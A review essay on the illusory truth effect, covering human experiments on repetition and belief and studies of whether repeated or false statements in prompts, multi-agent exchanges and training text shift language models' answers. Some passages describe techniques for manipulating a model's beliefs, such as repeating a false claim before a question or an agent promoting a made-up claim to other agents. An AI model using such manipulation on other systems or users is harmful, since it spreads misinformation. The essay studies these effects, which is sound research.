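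Mikell and Powell (2025) note in *Illusory implications* that participants in that experiment answered faster when a statement contradicted an earlier one than when it was new. The contradictions were apparently easier to process, yet they seemed less true. But they also see a weakness in the experiment, because nobody had warned the participants that the first statements might be false. Participants could have taken those statements as facts, in which case rejecting the contradictions later was ordinary learning.

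In their own three experiments, Mikell and Powell told participants that some of the statements were false. They wrote 24 pairs of statements, each with a false premise and a second statement that the premise either supports or rules out. One premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which would mean it went ahead during both world wars. Another was that no US astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. This rules out the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, but only if the reader works out that Columbia had a crew and that they would have died.

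In the exposure phase, participants saw some of the premises and judged their truth, rated how interesting they were, or picked the more believable of two statements, depending on the experiment. They later rated related statements. In all three experiments, seeing a premise raised the ratings of statements it supported and lowered the ratings of those it ruled out. The lower ratings are hard to attribute to fluency because no current account explains how reading one sentence would make a loosely related one harder to process.

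The effect is small. When Mikell and Powell reduced the ratings to "true" or "false", they estimated that a supporting premise would raise acceptance of a statement from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent in the first two experiments and 53 per cent in the third. A premise that ruled the statement out would lower acceptance by the same amount. In the third experiment, the interval for this estimate included zero, although the interval from the main analysis of the full ratings narrowly excluded it.

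Mikell and Powell conclude that people partly believe what they read, even when they know it could be false, and then reason from it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had earlier made a similar proposal, that people first accept every idea they understand and reject some afterwards. Mikell and Powell's conclusion would also mean that exposure produces a little of what the first section called endorsement, since people use the claim to judge other claims. Mikell and Powell think this happens in addition to the fluency effect, so a person can feel that a sentence is familiar and also draw conclusions from it.

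### Whether knowledge protects people

Repeating a false claim can make it seem truer even to people who know it is false, as *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reports. For example, people who know that the Pacific is the largest ocean may still find "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" more believable after repetition.

Researchers compared two models of how someone answers "true" or "false". In both models, *K* is the chance of retrieving the relevant knowledge, *F* is the chance, raised by repetition, of relying on fluency, and *G* is the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps.

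In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and answer correctly if they find what they need. If they don't, they may rely on fluency and answer "true", or else they guess. The probability that they call a false statement true is therefore

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)F + (1-K)(1-F)G.$$

In the fluency-first model, people who rely on fluency answer "true" straight away, even if they could have retrieved the right answer. Only the others search their memory, and they guess if the search fails. The probability becomes

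$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G.$$

Suppose that *G* is 0.5 and that repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2. The probabilities of the answer "true" are then as follows:

| Statement | New (*F* = 0) | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, *K* = 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| True, *K* = 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| False, *K* = 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

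The models make different predictions only for false statements that people know something about. For these, repetition raises the share of "true" answers by 4 percentage points if people use their knowledge first and by 16 if they use fluency first. For true statements, the order makes no difference, because knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true".

The order also determines whether repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood. In the knowledge-first model, the gap between how often people call true and false statements "true" stays at 0.60, because repetition only makes them more likely to say "true" when they don't know the answer. In the fluency-first model, the gap shrinks to 0.48.

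Fazio, Brashier and colleagues tested statements that people were likely to know about and statements that they were unlikely to know about, and checked each participant's knowledge separately. Repetition increased belief in both kinds. The fluency-first model fitted the answers well but the knowledge-first model did not, so the researchers concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

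This conclusion depends on both models' assumption that people are as good at recognising known truths as at rejecting known falsehoods. Shechter and Klauer challenge that assumption in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025). A true statement matches what a person has stored in memory, which makes the memory easier to find. A false one matches it less well, and even a person who finds the right memory still has to notice the conflict.

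The knowledge-first model also predicts that falsehoods gain more than truths from repetition if *K* is lower for falsehoods, because people then answer without knowledge more often. When Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data with separate values of *K*, the model now fitted well, with an estimated *K* of 0.68 for known truths and 0.26 for known falsehoods. Participants evidently often lacked the knowledge to reject the falsehoods classed as "known". Shechter and Klauer note that a false statement could be classed this way if just 60 per cent of an earlier sample had answered correctly.

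Shechter and Klauer then fitted revised versions of both models to seven existing data sets, and neither fitted clearly better. To distinguish between the models, they needed falsehoods that people would almost certainly recognise as false. With *K* at 0.95 and the other values as before, repetition would raise the acceptance of a falsehood from 2.5 per cent to 3 per cent in the knowledge-first model, but to 22 per cent in the fluency-first model.

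The first experiment tested 198 people on true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition affected the implausible falsehoods least (*d* = 0.17, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths). The knowledge-first model fitted the answers, but the fluency-first model did not, even in a version that allowed repetition to affect implausible statements differently.

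In the second experiment, 126 German students saw a helpful or irrelevant cue before each statement. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", a helpful cue was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful cues made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the other model, but it still did not fit well (*p* = 0.001). One reason is that repetition raised acceptance of true statements more than of false ones, and both models predict the opposite.

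Shechter and Klauer conclude that people consult their knowledge first and rely on fluency to the extent that knowledge is missing. The first experiment is good evidence against the 2015 version of the fluency-first model, in which a person who relies on fluency calls a statement true however absurd it is. But fluency could also work by degrees, as in the simulation in the previous section, where an equal boost for every statement rarely made an absurd one seem true. If so, a small effect on absurd claims does not show that knowledge blocked fluency. Aktepe and Heck (2025) have since turned that simulation into a full statistical model in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*.

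Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments, with 170, 208 and 240 people, but the results did not settle the dispute. They told participants that a minority or a majority of the statements were true (30 or 70 per cent in the first two experiments, 25 or 75 in the third). This should change how people guess without changing what they know. When they pooled everyone's answers, the fluency-first model did best in all three experiments. When they allowed for differences between people, a knowledge-first model with separate values of *K* did best in the first two and the fluency-first model did best in the third.

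They also found a problem with *F*. In the second experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of *F* for repeated statements was 0.05 among people who expected few true statements and 0.22 among those who expected many. Participants learned what proportion to expect only after the exposure phase, when repetition had already made the statements easier to process. *F* must therefore reflect something besides ease, perhaps people's willingness to trust the feeling of ease.

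In both models, knowledge protects people from being misled by repetition only if they retrieve it when they need it. Someone who could name the Pacific as the largest ocean in a quiz may still fail to think of it when reading that the Atlantic is the largest. The models differ in how often repetition misleads people who would otherwise have thought of the correct answer.

### When repetition is good evidence

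Trusting repeated claims may still be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an argument by Nadia Brashier and Elizabeth Marsh that a matter has one true account but many false ones, so people are likely to hear the true account more often than any particular false one.

Suppose that half of the claims a person meets are true, and that the person meets a true claim again with probability 0.3 and a false one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true, given a second encounter, is

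$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.6.$$

The second encounter multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two recurrence rates, which is 1.5 here. If people copy falsehoods as often as truths, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.5. If falsehoods spread more easily and the two rates are swapped, a second encounter should lower the probability to 0.4. This may happen on some social media, since Mikell and Powell cite evidence that false news spreads faster than factual news. The habit of trusting repeated claims therefore helps only where true claims recur more often than false ones.

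In a typical experiment, the experimenter chooses which statements to repeat without regard to their truth, so true and false statements are equally likely to be repeated and repetition is no evidence of truth. Yet in Mikell and Powell's third experiment, false premises influenced later ratings even though every choice participants made came with a reminder that the statements could be false. Giving people a reason to stop treating ease of processing as a sign of truth is evidently not enough to make them stop. Unkelbach's experiments suggest that practice with statements for which ease is a misleading sign works better.

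Even where true claims recur more often than false ones, further encounters with a claim add evidence only if they are independent. If nine people each check the date of the first Olympic basketball tournament and report the same year, each report multiplies the odds that the year is right by 1.5 under the assumptions above. Together, the nine reports raise even odds to about 38 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If one person checks and the other eight copy the answer, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, because the eight would have copied the year whether it was right or wrong.

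People are not good at distinguishing repetition by one source from agreement among independent sources. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007), Weaver, Garcia and colleagues asked people to estimate how widely a group shared an opinion. Hearing one member repeat the opinion raised the estimates almost as much as hearing it from several members. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar effect on belief. People who read several articles supporting a claim were about as confident in it when all the articles relied on the same primary source as when each had its own.

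In Hassan and Barber's experiments, truth ratings levelled off with repetition, well short of near certainty. Independent reports would keep multiplying the odds that a claim is true, so nine of them should leave a person almost certain. The levelling off is closer to the right response to copies of a single report, though the participants may not have reasoned about sources at all. A sentence may stop getting easier to read after a few repetitions.

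*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that repetition also makes the source of a claim seem more credible, even though hearing a speaker repeat a claim reveals nothing new about the speaker's accuracy. If this happens because the statements now seem truer, people are counting the same repetition twice, as evidence for the claim and for the speaker's credibility. By contrast, the newspaper interview about microcredits described in the previous section reduced trust in the speaker.

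## Repeating a claim in a model's prompt

Researchers can run the psychologists' experiment on a language model by putting both the statements to read and the statements to rate in the prompt. Two teams have done this and asked for truth ratings. Others have repeated false statements in prompts and measured something else, usually whether the model changed its answer to a question.

### The first copy of the human experiment

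In 2023, Griffin and colleagues gave the same rating task to 1,000 UK residents and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is no longer available. The researchers wrote 100 statements for the task, from "Most American homes have a fridge" to "Gravity is a social construct".

Each participant rated 32 statements in the exposure phase and 32 in the test phase, with 16 appearing in both. They rated each statement on a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from "very sad" to "very cheerful"). A participant might rate one statement for interest first and truth later, and another for truth both times.

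GPT-3 kept no memory from one prompt to the next, so the test prompt began with a recap of the ratings from the exposure phase, for example that the participant had found "Most frogs are green" quite uninteresting. The request for new ratings followed. The human participants saw no recap.

For each statement, Griffin and colleagues took the mean rating *r* from participants who had not seen it before and the mean rating *r′* from those who had. They then fitted a line:

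$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the gain for a statement that starts at 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt is how much the gain changes with the starting rating. For truth ratings, the tilt was −0.15 in people and −0.18 in GPT-3, so doubtful statements gained more than accepted ones. With an offset of 0.26, a statement that people first rated 2 would gain about half a point, and one they rated 5 would gain almost nothing.

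| Rating in the test phase | Offset in people | Offset in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, after rating another attribute | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Truth, after rating truth | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Interest, after rating another attribute | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment, after rating another attribute | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Importance, after rating another attribute | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Only the offsets in the first row differ significantly from zero. In both people and GPT-3, earlier exposure raised only truth ratings, and only when the participant had not already judged the statement's truth. The human results fit the other studies of judging truth at first sight. For GPT-3, the lack of a significant effect in the second row may have a simpler explanation, because the recap displayed the earlier truth rating and the model could have copied it.

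The agreement was also weaker for individual statements. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0. GPT-3's gains varied much more from statement to statement than people's did, and Griffin and colleagues say they can't be fully confident that the result would hold for a list written by someone else. The experiment showed that one model, now withdrawn, could produce the human pattern with one list of statements.

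### A simulated news feed

Bouleimen and colleagues reused the 100 statements in September 2026 to test four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. They prompted each model to act as a Twitter user and reshare, comment on or ignore each post. After five feeds, the model used a seven-point scale to rate the statement that had appeared in every feed and three new statements. Each statement appeared with ten different sets of filler posts, and the researchers ran every version three times. With four attributes to rate, and two temperatures for every model except GPT-5-nano, this produced 336,000 ratings.

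The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, with the researchers' interpretation.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere exposure effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small illusory truth effect, reversed mere exposure effect |
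| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 | No effect on truth, mild scepticism |

The interpretation of Gemma's results seems generous. Its truth ratings rose the most, but its importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point, whereas people in the 2023 experiment showed no gain on either. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the 2023 equation, with the midpoint moved to 4. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so a statement in the middle of the scale gained about as much in importance as in truth. Most of Gemma's truth gain could therefore come from a general tendency to rate familiar material higher, with a smaller effect specific to truth.

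Llama's gain of 0.10 is less certain than its significance level suggests. Bouleimen and colleagues found that running the same prompt three times gave nearly identical ratings, yet their final analysis counts the three runs as independent. If three runs carry no more information than one, the *t*-value for this gain (the estimate divided by its standard error) falls from 3.5 to about 2, which is barely significant.

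Repetition also explains very little of the variation in the ratings. Repetition, attribute and model, with all their combinations, account for 6.4 per cent of the variance, so repetition alone accounts for less. Differences between statements account for another 24 per cent, and differences between feeds, which vary in the filler posts surrounding a statement, account for 25 per cent.

The design compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether the second to fifth exposures added anything to the first. It also leaves out larger models. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that large commercial models may behave differently, since safety training could suppress human-like biases. They also tried a small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, but dropped it after the pilot because its answers exceeded the length limit.

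### False statements before a question

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, tested whether repeating a false statement in the prompt can change a model's correct answers. From 1,000 trivia questions, they kept those that a model answered correctly. They then put a false statement before each question, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" before the question of who directed the film. The statement appeared once, twice, five or ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

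| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for the true answer | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 85.3 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

Bouleimen and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resist repeated false information. Both models resisted it better than the two smaller models, but ten copies of the false statement still lowered GPT-4o's score by 30 percentage points. An unrelated statement in the same position lowered it by only 3, so the content of the false statement mattered.

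In every model, the first two copies caused most of the switches from right to wrong answers, and the next eight added few. Hassan and Barber's curve for people also flattens, but it shows an average rating, while this one shows how many answers have switched. This curve can flatten because the answers that were easy to switch have already switched. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, a model read a question followed by more and more copies of the same assertion, and its prediction approached a limit that depended on the model and the question. Some answers never switched however often the assertion appeared, while others were certain to switch eventually.

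The models also became more confident in their wrong answers as the number of repetitions grew. Fastowski and Kasneci suspect that the repetition convinced the models. But a model that merely copies a name from the prompt would also give that name a high probability, and repeating the claim ten times makes copying easier.

When the prompt asked for the "true" answer, ten copies of the claim lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points instead of 30. Part of the original drop therefore came from the model following the text in the prompt even though it could still produce the right answer. The same change hardly helped Llama-2-13B, which ended at 17.7 per cent instead of 15.8.

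### Copies and independent sources

Repetition in a prompt can look like agreement between several sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated repetition from agreement in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They used invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not have learned about them in training. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. They measured how much the model's probabilities shifted when the tables included the names of their sources.

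With one table from each side, most models favoured a government office over a social media user. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

- The prompt showed its table twice, under the names of two different users. This moved the models' preference by 34 percentage points on average, enough to make all of them favour social media.
- The prompt showed the table twice under the same user's name. The shift was nearly as large, at 30 points, although no new source had been added.
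- The prompt showed the table once, with two users named above it. The shift was only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

The models' answers depended on how many times the table appeared and hardly at all on how many people it came from. People make a similar mistake when one person repeats an opinion. Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect.

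The effect also occurs when the claim is reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was given up to ten documents that all contradicted its initial answer. With only one or two documents, distinct pieces of evidence changed its answer more often than rewordings of a single piece, but with more documents the rewordings changed it more often.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Instructing models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4b to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent in one comparison and 78 per cent in another. A developer's training choices can thus largely remove a model's sensitivity to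 repetition, which makes it less surprising that the four models in the news-feed experiment behaved so differently.

In these tests, the model chooses between two claims and has no information about either except what is in the prompt. A person rating the basketball claim can at least compare it with what they know about the Olympics.

### Larger models and longer contexts

Experiments with larger models have mostly mixed repetition with argument. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on an issue before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 55 per cent of its stated positions. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, it changed 73 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25 per cent after debate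 and 27 per cent after persuasion.

Reading had less effect. After reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27 per cent of its answers to survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent. When GPT-5 researched a topic on the web instead, it changed only 1.7 per cent. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text ends up in the context.

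If arguments caused these changes, removing the relevant passages should reduce them. Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question and found no consistent reduction. They conclude that the general framing of a long text matters more than its statements about the topic. This would make the result more like a mere-exposure effect. However, each percentage in this test seems to be based on only about 30 cases, and the rest of a conservative book still contains arguments for conservative positions.

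In the newest of these experiments, claims reached the models repeatedly and through several channels. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let six copies of a model exchange messages, search a simulated web and keep private notes over ten rounds. One copy had instructions to promote a made-up claim and publish articles supporting it. Other copies that accepted the claim then published their own articles.

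The models accepted at most 9 per cent of the claims when Yu and colleagues asked about them without any of this material. After ten rounds, the average acceptance rate was 40 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B, the highest of the ten models. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

It is unclear how much of this is due to repetition. The articles looked like evidence, and the claims were about things that do not exist, so the models had no stored facts to check them against. Raising the number of promoters from one to five, with five other copies to convince, increased acceptance only from 84 to 88.5 per cent. Most of the acceptance apparently came from the first promoter, though that promoter had already repeated the claim in every round.

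The private notes worked more like human memory, since a claim could influence a later round after the original message was gone. When Yu and colleagues removed the promoter halfway through, acceptance hardly changed in the two models they tested. But the models could still find the old articles, so the notes may not explain why acceptance persisted. A correction sent to every copy reduced acceptance to 28 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without one.

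None of these experiments tested whether a large reasoning model rates a bare statement as truer after it appears several times in the prompt. GPT-5-nano's lack of response to repeated posts is compatible with GPT-5's large shifts after debate, because the models differ in size and a debate, unlike a repeated post, supplies reasons.

### What a prompt experiment can show about training

A prompt does not change a model's weights, and Fastowski and Kasneci acknowledge that their method leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged. They propose training on the false statements as a next step. The earlier copies also remain in the prompt while the model answers. The 2023 experiment went furthest in this respect, because its prompt included an explicit recap of which statements GPT-3 had seen and how it had rated them.

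A model may also show the effect because its training text contains traces of people being influenced by repetition, and the model reproduces them. Griffin and colleagues call this the "parrot" explanation. They also consider three other explanations, which could hold at the same time. The model's internal activity might differ for statements it has already processed, much as fluency does in people, and this might make the word "true" more likely. In ordinary usage, the word "true" might be better suited to statements people have heard before. Or the model might have learned a pattern that was not in its training text.

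Griffin and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 could stand in for people in research on influence, as mice do in research on drugs. A good imitator would serve that purpose, but imitation is a problem for anyone studying what the model itself treats as true. A model can predict that a survey participant would circle a 5 without using the claim for anything else. The news-feed experiment encourages this kind of prediction by giving the model the role of a Twitter user.

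A model trained to be helpful may also take ten repetitions of the false statement about Hitchcock as a hint that the user wants an answer based on it. GPT-4o's smaller losses when asked for the true answer fit this reading. So does Sutradhar and Roger's finding that an unmodified model almost always names the prompt as the source of a false fact it accepts from it. Human participants may pick up hints too, but general warnings do not reliably change the effect of repetition on them.

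Further questions could help to separate these possibilities. If a model rates the basketball claim higher after five posts, researchers could ask it to count the Olympic tournaments up to 1960, or ask it for the date without giving it the role of a Twitter user. Geng and colleagues come closest to such a test because they also measured what the models did. For instance, they checked whether a model that had changed its stated view on veganism would then choose a different restaurant. After debate, GPT-5 changed 55 per cent of its stated positions and 41 per cent of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25 per cent of its stated positions and 40 per cent of its actions.

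A negative result in a prompt experiment is just as limited. GPT-5-nano did not rate posts higher when they were repeated, but repetition in its training text could still have affected its first rating of every statement. The experiment holds training constant and varies only the prompt, so it cannot detect that effect. Bouleimen and colleagues see a related problem in their own design, since the models' training data may have included some of the statements in similar words.

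Griffin and colleagues considered fine-tuning GPT-3 on the statements as the exposure phase, then asking for truth ratings in a fresh prompt that included none of the exposure text. They thought this worth investigating but rejected it for their purpose because it seemed more like asking people about "facts learnt at school" than like the standard experiment. That similarity is a reason to prefer fine-tuning for studying the effects of training, because a model answering a user doesn't have its training text in its prompt either.

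## Fact frequency in training text and what models recall

Researchers mostly study how pretraining affects what large models recall by counting how often a fact occurs in the training text and checking whether the trained model can reproduce it.

### Counting a fact

It is hard to count how often a fact appears in training text, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) approximated the count in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, whatever else those documents say. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database.

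To check such counts, they read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33 per cent had enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent had some relevant information. A count of 100 documents may therefore include only about 33 that state the fact.

Others have counted smaller units of text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer under any of their known names. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. For example, the Buffalo Bills football team may appear as "Buffalo" or "the team", but "Buffalo" may also mean the city. Over 97 per cent of the passages they retrieved for an entity referred to it, compared with as low as 27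 per cent for a plain text search that included every alias and ignored capital letters.

When developers keep the training text secret, researchers can't count how often a fact appears in it, so they need a substitute. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Gottesman and colleagues had trained their own models, so they could compare page views with real counts. The number of passages that mention the subject and answer together matched accuracy more closely than page views or the counts for the subject or answer alone.

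### How recall rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on quiz questions rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents in its training text. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

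People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped substantially on questions that had lost many documents and hardly at all on those that had lost few. This is good evidence that training on the documents causes the recall.

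Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern with page views, and that larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion weights answered 15 and 16 per cent correctly, and a version of GPT-3 answered 19 per cent. Some of these correct answers may be guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality.

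In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (May 2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The program SourceVerify checked the 8,913 resulting references against bibliographic databases, and a language model judged their relevance. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the other authors evaluated it separately against human ratings and found that it never passed an invented reference, though it failed to confirm some real ones.

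For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here *P* is the number of weights in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1. The formula gives the following values:

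| Model size | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to interference between facts. A model stores more facts than its internal space has separate directions, so the facts overlap. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less overlap. The formula fits this explanation, but the researchers say they did not derive it this way, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model were to the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

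The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds another 18. Smith and colleagues report that the formula explains between 74 and 94 per cent within single model families. However, each family supplied only three to six models, and the paper gives the same range for the effect of size within families, so the range is weak evidence about the effect of frequency.

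A more serious problem is that *S* counts the works on a topic, not how often each reference occurs in the training text. A larger literature also offers more real works to choose from. A model asked for ten references on climate change can name the ten most famous, while on rural dropout it must recall a good share of everything written. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* mixes frequency with the number of works available. Their citation data bear more directly on frequency. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version. If much-cited papers also appear more often in training text, small models recall only the most frequent ones, and larger models also recall less frequent ones.

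Christoph and colleagues avoided substitutes by training eight small models on the same Wikipedia text, with two sizes for each of four architectures (ways of arranging a model's computations). The models chose between sentences with different answers, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with another city. On facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, all eight scored between 79 and 89 per cent. On rarer facts, they scored between 26 and 33 per cent, and here the larger version of each architecture always did better. To compare how much models gain per exposure, the researchers fitted the curve

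$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}},$$

where *x* is the number of matching sentences and *F* is the chance of a correct choice. The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns. It ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. With α at 0.120, the chance is 12 per cent with no matching sentence, 19 per cent with one, 34 per cent with ten, 49 per cent with 100 and 62 per cent with 1,000.

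The curve is more useful for ranking models than for predicting their scores. For the smaller GPT-2 model, it predicts 67 per cent even at 100,000 sentences, yet that model got 83 per cent right on facts that appeared in more than 1,024 sentences. The actual scores still show that recall keeps improving over hundreds of exposures, whereas people's truth ratings in Hassan and Barber's experiments had almost stopped rising after nine.

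Christoph and colleagues found that a larger model helps mainly with rare facts, but Mallen and colleagues found that it helps mainly with popular ones. An S-shaped curve can reconcile these results, because a larger model gains most on facts that it is halfway to recalling. Those facts vary with the test. Choosing an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing one, so even small models may already score close to the maximum on frequent facts in a multiple-choice test.

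### Learning and forgetting

Accuracy at the end of training doesn't show which facts a model learned and forgot along the way. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with up to 1 billion weights and saved thousands of intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They knew which passages a model was trained on between any two checkpoints. Every 20,000 training steps, they tested the largest model and counted a fact as learned if its answer had changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if the reverse had happened.

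Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. The model forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts that occurred in more than 1,000 passages between tests, and it learned 8 per cent of those that occurred in only 1 to 10 passages. Part of the forgetting occurred because the model had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget. An answer can also change if two candidates have similar probabilities and these shift slightly. Still, a thousand exposures do not guarantee that a small model will continue to give the right answer later.

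How a passage refers to its subject may matter too. For very frequent facts, the model did better when more of the passages named both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using words such as "he" or "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not vary this themselves, so the difference may have another cause.

### One fact under several names

If a model learned only strings of words, seeing a fact under one name would not help it answer questions that use another name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,672 facts in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked about each subject under its Wikipedia article title and under other names that redirect to the same article. The open model Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

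All 13 models in the study sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Aliases and initials caused this more often than variant spellings. The article title was not always the best name to use. Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when he was called "Pepillo II".

For models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each entity occurred under any name and how often it occurred under the name used in the question. Because the two counts tend to rise together, they computed partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows one count after controlling for the other. When the question used the entity's article title, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.15 with the entity's total count and about zero with the title's count. When the question used another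 name, the partial correlations were 0.15 for the entity's count and 0.06 for the name's. For these other names, the largest OLMo 2 model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the name's count (0.11) than with the entity's (0.07).

These correlations are weak, but they suggest that exposures under one name partly carry over to another. A count of exact wordings would therefore understate a model's exposure to a fact. Similarly, repetition still affects people's truth ratings when the wording changes.

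### Frequent facts against a contradicting prompt

To endorse a fact, a model must both recall it and keep to it when challenged. In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated and extended a 2023 experiment by Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about that country's capital. The model could answer from its training (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London). The 2026 study used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries and tested 31 models.

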